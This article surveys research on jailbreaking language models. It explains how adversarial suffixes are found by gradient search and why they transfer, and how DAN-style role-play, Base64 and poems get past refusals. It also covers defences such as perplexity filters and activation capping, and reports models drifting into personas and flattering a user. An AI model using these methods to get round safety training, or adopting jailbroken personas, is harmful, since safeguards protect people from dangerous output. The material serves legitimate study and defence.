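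Their examples are less mysterious than their theory. They recommend replacing "Tell me about marketing" with a request for three digital marketing strategies for a small business, in 200 words with bullet points. They also suggest that someone planning a trip to London should mention the dates, the size of the family and the restaurants they like. This is good advice, but a human travel agent would need the same information. The longer prompts work better because the user has stated what they want, so the idea of ritual isn't needed to explain the improvement.

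Malefyt and Artz also describe prompts that Artz wrote for a set of research tools. One begins by telling the model that it is an expert qualitative researcher, which they say transforms it into the required persona. They don't compare these prompts with plain ones, so the examples can't show which parts of the prompts matter. In the controlled tests, expert roles could make open-ended answers deeper but rarely made factual answers more accurate.

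They are open about the professional advantage of their theory. If prompting is a specialised ritual, they argue, anthropologists can explain to employers why they get better results from AI than other people do. Anthropologists may well get better results, since they know which questions to ask about a culture and can tell when an answer is shallow. But that advantage would come from knowing anthropology, and an employer could test this by giving the same prompts to someone without the training.

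Their most practical suggestion is that colleagues share the judgement behind their prompts as well as the prompts. If someone writes a note such as "I added the dates because the first answer assumed winter", the next person can tell when the dates are needed.

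## How can a meaningless string of characters defeat a refusal?

The strings that look most like spells are adversarial suffixes, which attackers find by computer search. A typical one is a meaningless jumble of word fragments, punctuation and stray words. The prompts that people trade online are nearly always readable, even the ones they call spells.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) described token sequences that could fool earlier language models when added to any text. Here "trigger" means a string found by a search, not one the model was built to respond to. The paper warned that such strings make attacks much easier, because one person can find a string and anyone can use it. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues made the approach work reliably on models with safety training, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial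 Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

### What the search measures

A computer search needs a goal that it can express as a number. Zou and colleagues could have searched for a suffix that produced one particular harmful answer, but a request usually has many possible answers, and the model might find a different one more likely. They chose the opening of the reply instead. Their program looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing and restating the request, on the theory that a model that has begun this way will usually carry on. The number to minimise, called the loss, is:

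loss = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The suffix search uses the same loss as pretraining, but it adjusts the text instead of the model's weights.

The opening has to restate the request because a suffix could produce a single word of agreement just by changing the subject. If the suffix changed the request to one for a joke, for example, the model would agree and tell a joke.

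### A toy search

Suppose a user wants a small imaginary model to answer "mango" and types "Name a fruit" followed by three filler tokens. At first, "mango" has a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.61. The program improves the filler by replacing one token at a time.

With three positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 300,000 possible replacements. Running the model on all of them would take too long, so the program calculates a gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss would change if the input moved slightly towards each possible token. One pass backwards through the model's arithmetic gives an estimate for every replacement. The estimates are rough, because a slope describes a very small change and replacing a whole token is a large one, so the program uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist and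 keeps the replacement with the lowest measured loss. The table shows three candidates from the first round, with invented numbers.

| Replacement | Estimated loss | Actual probability of "mango" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second token becomes "kettle" | 2.9 | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| First token becomes "Tuesday" | 3.3 | 0.040 | 3.22 |
| Third token becomes "]]" | 3.5 | 0.008 | 4.83 |

"Kettle" had the best estimate, but "Tuesday" did best when the program tried it, so the program keeps "Tuesday" without anyone needing to know why it helped. The program then calculates new slopes for the new string and repeats the process. The probability of "mango" might rise to 0.11, then 0.35, then 0.62, which makes it the most likely answer even though the three tokens have nothing to do with mangoes.

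Zou and colleagues built on an earlier program, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in each round and compares replacements only there. Their program compares replacements across all positions. In tests of making Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce exact strings chosen in advance, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88%. Two other existing search methods never succeeded.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for replacements that lower the total. Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to develop one suffix for each of two models, then tried each suffix on 100 new requests. The suffix for Vicuna worked on 98% of them, and the one for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta, worked on 84%. Each was a universal jailbreak, at least for the model it was developed on.

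### Why nobody finds these strings by guessing

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible versions. A computer testing a billion every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27.

Even with this many possible strings, guessing would be easy if one in ten worked. Many strings do work, since searches from different random starting points find different ones. But random strings have very little effect in the experiments that include them for comparison, so the working ones must be a tiny fraction of the total.

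Some suffixes are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found contained a garbled instruction about how to begin the reply, although the search started from arbitrary text and nothing in it favored English. A person could come up with that instruction unaided, but it has little effect when written plainly. Asking GPT-3.5 to begin with words of agreement raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, while the best short suffix raised it to 47.4%.

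### How far a few tokens can push a model

When someone rewords a question without trying to influence the answer, the answer usually changes only if two options were already close in probability. A computer search for the right wording can overcome much larger gaps. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used such a search to measure how often putting up to ten tokens in front of a passage could make a chosen token the most likely continuation. The passages came from Wikipedia and were 8 to 32 tokens long.

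| Chosen next token | Share of searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next in Wikipedia | Over 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model rated most likely | At least 85% |
| One picked at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% |

The first two figures hold for all three models tested, and the last is for Falcon-7b, a small open model. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. When the searches for random tokens succeeded, low-ranked tokens generally needed no more added tokens than high-ranked ones. A very improbable reply can therefore be easy to produce with the right prefix. The true figures could be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

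Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of control. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. A desired output from one layer of attention is impossible to reach with k added tokens if:

‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ

Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the original text and points away from the desired output. The quantity γ depends on the layer's weights and the original text. If γ is 2 and Y⊥ has a length of 10, four added tokens cannot be enough, because 4 × 2 is only 8. The limit rises with k, so longer additions can overcome a larger Y⊥. But the proof covers a single layer, and real models have many, so it can't show that any particular refusal is safe. The experiments also forced only one token, whereas a jailbreak has to affect a whole reply.

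### A direction for refusal

These results show that short strings can have large effects, but they don't explain why some strings defeat refusals. To find out, researchers have examined a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A token often has thousands of these numbers at each layer, and researchers can treat them as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

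Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these positions for harmful and harmless requests:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in that space. In each of 13 open models, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the removal didn't simply disable the models.

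A user can't edit a model's activations in this way, but every prompt affects them. Arditi and colleagues therefore checked what one suffix did inside a small Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and, as a control, with random tokens of the same length. The refusal direction was strong for the requests alone and with the random tokens, but with the suffix it was about as weak as for harmless requests. They studied only one suffix on one model and acknowledged that this was far from a full explanation.

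Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, provided much broader evidence. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, then tried each suffix on requests for which the search had not prepared it. They measured how far the suffix pushed the activations away from refusal:

push = (a · r) − (a′ · r)

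Here a is the model's activations for the request alone, a′ is its activations with the suffix, and the dot product gives each a score for how far it extends in the refusal direction. If a request scores 8 alone and 2 with the suffix, the push is 6. Suffixes with a larger push tended to work on more requests, and requests that scored lower without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. A new request's similarity to the one used in the search mattered much less, and some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others. This is what we would expect if suffixes mostly weaken refusal in general, whatever the subject of the request.

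*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety and those prompted by unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, though they shared a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a review, describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful, so a suffix doesn't have to make a harmful request look harmless.

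### Safety training that stops after a few words

Aiming for a compliant opening turned out to exploit a weakness in safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals usually open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-7B that had only been pretrained, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. The model had never been trained to refuse, but pretraining was enough for it to predict how a sentence with that beginning usually continues. When the researchers instead started safety-trained models' replies with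 the first tokens of a harmful answer, the models gave harmful answers more than half the time, up from almost never.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much safety training had changed the models at each point in a reply. They gave a safety-trained model and its pretrained version the same harmful answers and compared their probabilities for each next token:

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is the safety-trained model's probability for token i, and q(i) is the pretrained model's. D is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the models differed mostly in how their responses began.

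A plausible reason is that training gives a model few chances to learn to recover from a bad beginning. People who write training examples rarely write a reply that gives half of a dangerous answer and then refuses. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon begins every reply to a harmful request with an apology, so it produces hardly any bad beginnings.

If this explanation is right, training models to recover should make them harder to jailbreak. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that started harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it resisted several kinds of attack better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports similar progress with training in stages. Its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Models trained this way were also more resistant when someone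 else supplied the opening of the reply.

### Suffixes that capture attention

Chatbot software inserts a few markers between the user's message and the model's reply to show whose turn it is. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that suffixes have most of their effect at these markers. They made 1,200 suffixes for a small Google model, Gemma2-2B, each designed for a single request. Most of the suffixes also worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

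The researchers then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, which made the attacks fail consistently. Blocking other routes had much less effect. They also copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attempt into a failed one, and the failed attempt then succeeded in most cases. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one part of the process and observed the result.

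Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated what share of the attention contribution to the last marker came from each part of the prompt. The suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, but the correlation was moderate (0.55), so other things must matter too.

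This suggested a defence, which Ben-Tov and colleagues tested by weakening the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the markers. On a test set where the suffixes had worked 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2-2B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam fell by a percentage point or less.

### How the explanations fit together

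The three explanations describe different parts of one process. Normally, attention carries information about a harmful request to the markers before the reply. The refusal direction becomes strong there, and the model is likely to begin with an apology. When a suffix dominates the information reaching the markers, much less of it comes from the request. This weakens the refusal direction and makes a compliant opening more likely. After that opening, little prevents the model from continuing, because safety training mostly affected the first few words of its replies. The request is still in the prompt, so the model can use it to write the rest of the answer.

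Arditi and colleagues saw part of this sequence in their Qwen model. The eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that the markers matter. It inserted them again partway through a harmful answer, and the activations at the markers showed that the text was harmful much more clearly than the activations for the answer itself did.

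However, the suffixes must do more than produce a compliant opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and repeated their blocking experiment, cutting the link between the suffix and the markers still made most of the attacks fail.

An older proposal comes from *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), which found that a string of gibberish could lie close to meaningful text in a model's internal space, particularly the text the search was trying to produce. The model may then process the gibberish much as it would a readable instruction. This would fit the suffixes that contain fragments of instructions, and the other explanations could also be true. All of these explanations are limited because the detailed experiments on suffixes used open models with at most 13 billion weights, and nobody outside the companies can repeat them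 on the largest commercial chatbots.

### Do suffixes work on other models?

The search needs a model's weights to calculate its slopes, so an attacker can run it on a model that anyone can download, but not on ChatGPT or Claude. Zou and colleagues' most alarming claim was that suffixes from open models also worked on commercial ones. The table shows the attack success rates they reported for suffixes developed on Vicuna and a similar open model.

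| Model (2023) | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if it worked with any of three short suffixes or with a longer one that joined them. This reasonably measures the danger from someone who can try all four, but it exaggerates the reliability of any one string. Zou and colleagues also noted that the GPT figures might be misleading because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A suffix that works on Vicuna may work on ChatGPT because the two models are closely related.

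Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim more widely, on 13 open models. New suffixes developed in the same way worked on some models, but on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B they did not increase harmful answers on average. Suffixes developed on Llama2-7B-Chat didn't even work on the larger Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

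Training method seemed to matter most. The resistant models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused most harmful requests when asked directly, but adding a suffix easily got them to comply. On these weaker models, a suffix that worked on the requests used in the search often worked on requests about different subjects. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. "Universal" can mean that a suffix works on many requests or on many models, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

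Meade and colleagues claimed that the search doesn't reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that none exist. They stopped each search after 24 hours, and by then several searches on the resistant models had found nothing useful. They also scored success more strictly, which accounts for some of the gap between their results and the earlier ones.

More recent results mostly support them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that suffixes from this kind of search succeeded about 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested a related attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Suffixes developed on a small Qwen model succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time on most larger Qwen models, but less than 2%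 of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes designed to work on many tasks.

Relatedness isn't the only factor. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a more resistant Llama model worked better on a less resistant Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that one suffix worked on 93.1% of requests it wasn't designed for, although it scored poorly on the search's measure of success. The paper attributes suffixes that work on many requests to insufficient safety training rather than to anything basic about how language models represent text. The low figures for newer commercial models are consistent with that explanation, but their companies may also use filters that outsiders can't see.

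A low transfer rate doesn't mean a model is safe from other attacks. In the CASCADE tests, a different attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4 about 12% of the time on a single try and 44% with the maximum number of tries.

### Filters for gibberish

Meaningless text is easy to recognise, so a company can check for it before a prompt reaches the chatbot. One way is to use another language model to calculate how surprising the text is, on average:

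surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(token)

The sum runs over the n tokens in the text, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the tokens of an ordinary sentence typically have a probability of 0.1, its score is 2.3. If the tokens of a suffix typically have a probability of 0.0001, its score is 9.2, and the filter can reject it. A filter that is too strict will also reject harmless text that looks strange, such as computer code or a list of serial numbers.

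Another defence is for a company to make small changes to individual characters in every incoming prompt. Meade and colleagues cite research showing that many attacks stop working after such changes. A normal request will usually still make sense.

Zou and colleagues doubted that gibberish filters would be enough. In image recognition, where researchers have studied similar attacks for longer, attackers defeated detectors by searching for inputs that fooled both the detector and the main program. Attackers can also make the search favour more natural wording, though this leaves fewer strings to choose from. A gibberish filter also doesn't stop jailbreaks written in fluent English, such as those that shift the model's persona.

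### AI agents that improve the search

People designed the search methods described so far, but AI agents can now improve them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 existing methods and a fixed amount of computing power. The agents repeatedly rewrote the program that searches for suffixes, tested it and used the results to plan the next version.

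The resulting programs beat all the existing ones. Against an open OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the best one succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests that the agents hadn't seen, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Against a Meta model specially trained to resist hidden instructions, a second program raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. The agents had developed it on unrelated smaller models, using random words as targets, so they had found a generally better way of searching.

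Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting parts of existing methods, and few ideas were really new. Agents without the library did much worse. The people who shared jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord worked similarly, but the agents scored every version and tested the best ones on new targets.

The attacks in *Claudini* needed access to the target model's weights, so they don't show that agents can find suffixes for any commercial chatbot. But they also show that a defence can look strong only because nobody has searched hard enough for a way round it. The researchers argue that developers should at least test new defences against automated searches like theirs, and released their methods for this purpose.

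### The difference between a suffix and a charm

An adversarial suffix resembles a magic word in that its exact wording matters, the words seem unrelated to the effect, and someone can use it without understanding it. But the string comes from a search with a stated goal, and researchers can measure its effect against random text of the same length. They can also explain part of how it works, and blocking that part stops most of the attacks. There is no comparable evidence for promising a model a tip.

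That evidence is about a particular string used with a particular model. A suffix made for Vicuna in 2023 will probably do nothing when added to requests for an unrelated new chatbot. Someone who keeps using it anyway, and credits it for the occasional success, is relying on superstition.

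## Why do role-play and unusual styles get past refusals?

A role-play jailbreak asks the model to speak as a character who would not refuse. Anyone can write one, whereas adversarial suffixes are found by computer search. The best-known example is DAN, the "Do Anything Now" character whose variants spread through Reddit and Discord in 2023. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes how users told ChatGPT that it was a different AI model, with different rules from the ones OpenAI had set.

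Many users thought this freed the real ChatGPT from its filters. gHacks' *Here is how you talk with an unrestricted version of ChatGPT* describes the character, DAN, this way. In its example, ChatGPT gives two answers when asked whether it would like to be free of restrictions. The normal answer is that a language model has no personal desires, while DAN's begins "Of course". The same model wrote both, so DAN's answer is no better evidence of the model's wishes than the normal one.

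According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, DAN's inventor got the idea from Reddit users who were having ChatGPT do impressions, so he doesn't seem to have started out looking for a hidden self. In one impression, ChatGPT acted as a computer terminal, and in another as a teenage "mean girl" talking about Israel and the Palestinians. Presumably nobody thought the mean girl was the real ChatGPT. DAN was another impression, though the character also professed a deep desire to become a real person.

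### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how companies train models.

They called one of these weaknesses competing objectives. Training teaches a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. Suppose someone asks which tools would cut down a stop sign and tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. After that phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation, so the model answers the question.

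Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. It answered seven (22%) with the agreeable opening, two (6%) when they changed the opening to "Hello!", which fits a refusal just as well, and one (3%) with no jailbreak. These numbers are small, but they differ in the direction the explanation predicts.

DAN also creates a conflict between goals. Its prompt gives many detailed instructions for playing the character, and the model has learned to follow instructions. The prompt also tells the model to label its replies with the character's name, which makes a polite refusal in the assistant's usual style a less likely continuation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also classes claims that a request is for research or education as creating a conflict between goals, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful.

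The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a huge variety of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. A model can therefore learn to understand a kind of text without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned the code in pretraining and answered 34% of the harmful requests in the encoded test. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the requests.

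Greater ability can therefore create new weaknesses. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because a larger model understands more kinds of text, and safety training has to cover those too. They also thought that a simple filter could not protect a sophisticated model, because the filter would miss requests that only the model could read.

A single jailbreak may exploit both weaknesses, and fixing one kind of jailbreak doesn't fix the others. The most successful role-play prompt in the test, from JailbreakChat, worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. That training was rather blunt, because Claude also refused a harmless question when it came with the role-play. Yet at least one of the other attacks succeeded on Claude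 for each of the 32 requests.

### What role-play changes inside a model

Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they inferred their explanation from the models' answers. Researchers have since examined role-play in open models, whose activations they can measure.

One possibility is that a story disguises a harmful request so well that the model no longer registers it as harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that this isn't what happens. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how much the activations differed between the two. They did this at the request itself and again at the markers just before the model's reply, then compared the results with and without role-play:

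score = difference with role-play / difference without role-play

The numerator counts only the part of the difference that points in the original direction. If the difference is 10 without role-play and 9 with it, the score is 0.9, and the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost as clearly as before. When a jailbreak succeeded, the difference remained strong at the request but weakened at the markers. The model had detected the harm, but less of that information reached the point where the answer begins. Adversarial suffixes also have most of their effect at these markers, so role-play and gibberish suffixes may exploit much the same weakness.

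Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed some of the changes that role-play had made to the activations, and the models refused again. This is good evidence that the changes helped cause the jailbreak. They also split the role-play prompts into a character, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tried every combination. A part that did little alone could matter a lot when the others were present, so someone who edits a shared jailbreak one sentence at a time could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which sentences matter.

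### A map of 275 characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the characters a model can play. It used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hive minds, and wrote five prompts for each. Under each prompt, every model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role.

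Another model checked whether the answers were in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to get a position for that role. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation among the roles.

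The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the first end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions, so its distance from the fantastical characters set it apart.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly as:

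axis = average(default assistant) − average(characters)

A model's position on this axis measures how much its current activations resemble those of the assistant. A position far from the assistant isn't necessarily dangerous. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but a model that had been playing the demon gave more harmful answers to later questions. Across many roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant's end very rarely gave them.

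### Pushing a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding some of the direction to their activations. They began with roles that a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI, such as economist or debugger. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to stop calling themselves AIs. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it had been born in São Paulo.

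A stronger push often produced mystical and theatrical writing. Qwen, playing a debugger, wrote that its name was C-17 and that it prayed to "the god of the code". The researchers produced this writing by changing some numbers in models that had been asked only to play an economist or a debugger, though it can look like a message from something hidden. It also resembles what some users report after trying texts that supposedly awaken a chatbot.

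They also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a character likely to answer it. These persona jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character. Some of these answers were ugly opinions that suited the character rather than dangerous information, but the characters still had a very large effect.

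Pushing the models towards the assistant greatly reduced the number of harmful answers, and the models usually still engaged with the question instead of refusing. For example, Llama was playing an eco-extremist when a user asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without the push, but boycotts and complaints to regulators with it. Pushing the models away from the assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, although a very strong push also made the writing worse.

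### Setting a minimum

Constant steering would affect a model even when it was behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore developed a method called activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the assistant. Despite its name, it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis with a length of 1, h · v is the model's position on that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. Suppose τ is 5 and a jailbreak has moved the model to 2. The difference, h · v − τ, is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and brings the model back to 5. If the model is at 7, the difference is 2. The formula uses the smaller of the difference and 0, which is 0, so nothing changes.

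The researchers applied this at several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama. The best version reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had compared many versions on these same tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit. The reduction is also relative, so a jailbreak that works 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time.

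### Drifting without a jailbreak

Models can also drift away from the assistant persona when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the simulated user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI.

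Users often moved the model away from its assistant persona by pressing it to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept it close to that persona. In one conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same messages with activation capping, Qwen's answers were more measured.

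The latest message had the most influence on the model's position on the axis. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had just moved. Earlier messages mattered indirectly, because they affected what the user wrote next.

A practical question can therefore undo some of the effect of playing a character. In another conversation, Qwen played a broker who arranged insider trading, and at first it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen gradually moved back towards its usual assistant persona. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. This suggests that the role-play prompt had not permanently freed the model.

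These experiments were limited to simulated conversations with three models, none of which was among the most capable available or used extended reasoning. The assistant may also differ from other characters in ways that a single direction can't capture. However, the results agreed closely across models from three companies, so the axis is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

### Poems and stories

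If safety training covers too few kinds of text, an unusual style might get past refusals even without role-play. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the poems produced an unsafe answer, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

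The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse, because twenty poems by people trying to write jailbreaks are not a representative sample. This experiment is better because each poem can be compared with its prose original. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the nine companies.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
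| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Verse increased unsafe answers about fivefold overall. The paper's figure of "up to 18 times" applies only to Qwen3-Max, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. Verse made little difference to several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose, so "universal" is too strong. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its vulnerability than the model's size, which suggests that better safety training can largely prevent the problem.

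Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, raised several objections to the study by Bisconti and colleagues. The study didn't separate rhyme, metre and metaphor, so it couldn't show which of them mattered, or whether any unfamiliar style would have worked as well. A language model wrote most of the poems, and other models judged most of the answers. Bisconti and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of 600 answers and found strong agreement. But they withheld the poems for safety reasons, which makes the results hard for others to verify.

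A later test by another group found a smaller but still substantial effect. *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing jailbreaks on eight models. On average, a verse jailbreak worked about 35% of the time and a persona prompt about 14%, but which one worked better depended on the model. Verse succeeded about two-thirds of the time on Google's small Gemma-4-E4B, where the persona prompt rarely worked. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the persona prompt succeeded 60% of the time and verse 20%. This wasn't an exact replication, because the requests, poems and judges were different.

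Styles other than verse also work. In Luo and colleagues' test, requests written in various fan fiction styles succeeded 73% of the time. The poetry researchers later tested short stories in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) and reported an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. However, one of their tables gives the same 71.3% as the overall figure for the ten best-performing stories, so the average for all 40 may be lower.

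Members of the same laboratory later tried to find out what makes the poems work. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested individual features of poems on a mid-sized Qwen model. Removing the rhyme from 30 poems turned only five unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to 30 prose requests turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but the rhyme itself wasn't responsible. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that usually make a model more likely to refuse. No single poetic device explained the effect, which seemed to come from several oddities of style combined with the absence of those words.

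A simple program could use the model's attention patterns to tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but could predict whether an answer would be unsafe only about 66% of the time. This fits mismatched generalisation, because the model handled the style competently and still often failed to refuse. However, the poems were more than three times as long as the prose, so length could explain some of the effect.

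### Is there a truer model underneath?

People who used DAN were right that a character can change what a model does, and that a model can often provide information that the assistant withholds. They were wrong to conclude that the character is the real model and the assistant is a mask over it.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, pushing models away from the assistant role led to different identities in different models. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. This is evidence against there being one real model behind the assistant, since the same identity should then appear each time. The 275 roles included many that were far from the assistant, and the measurements did not identify any of them as the original.

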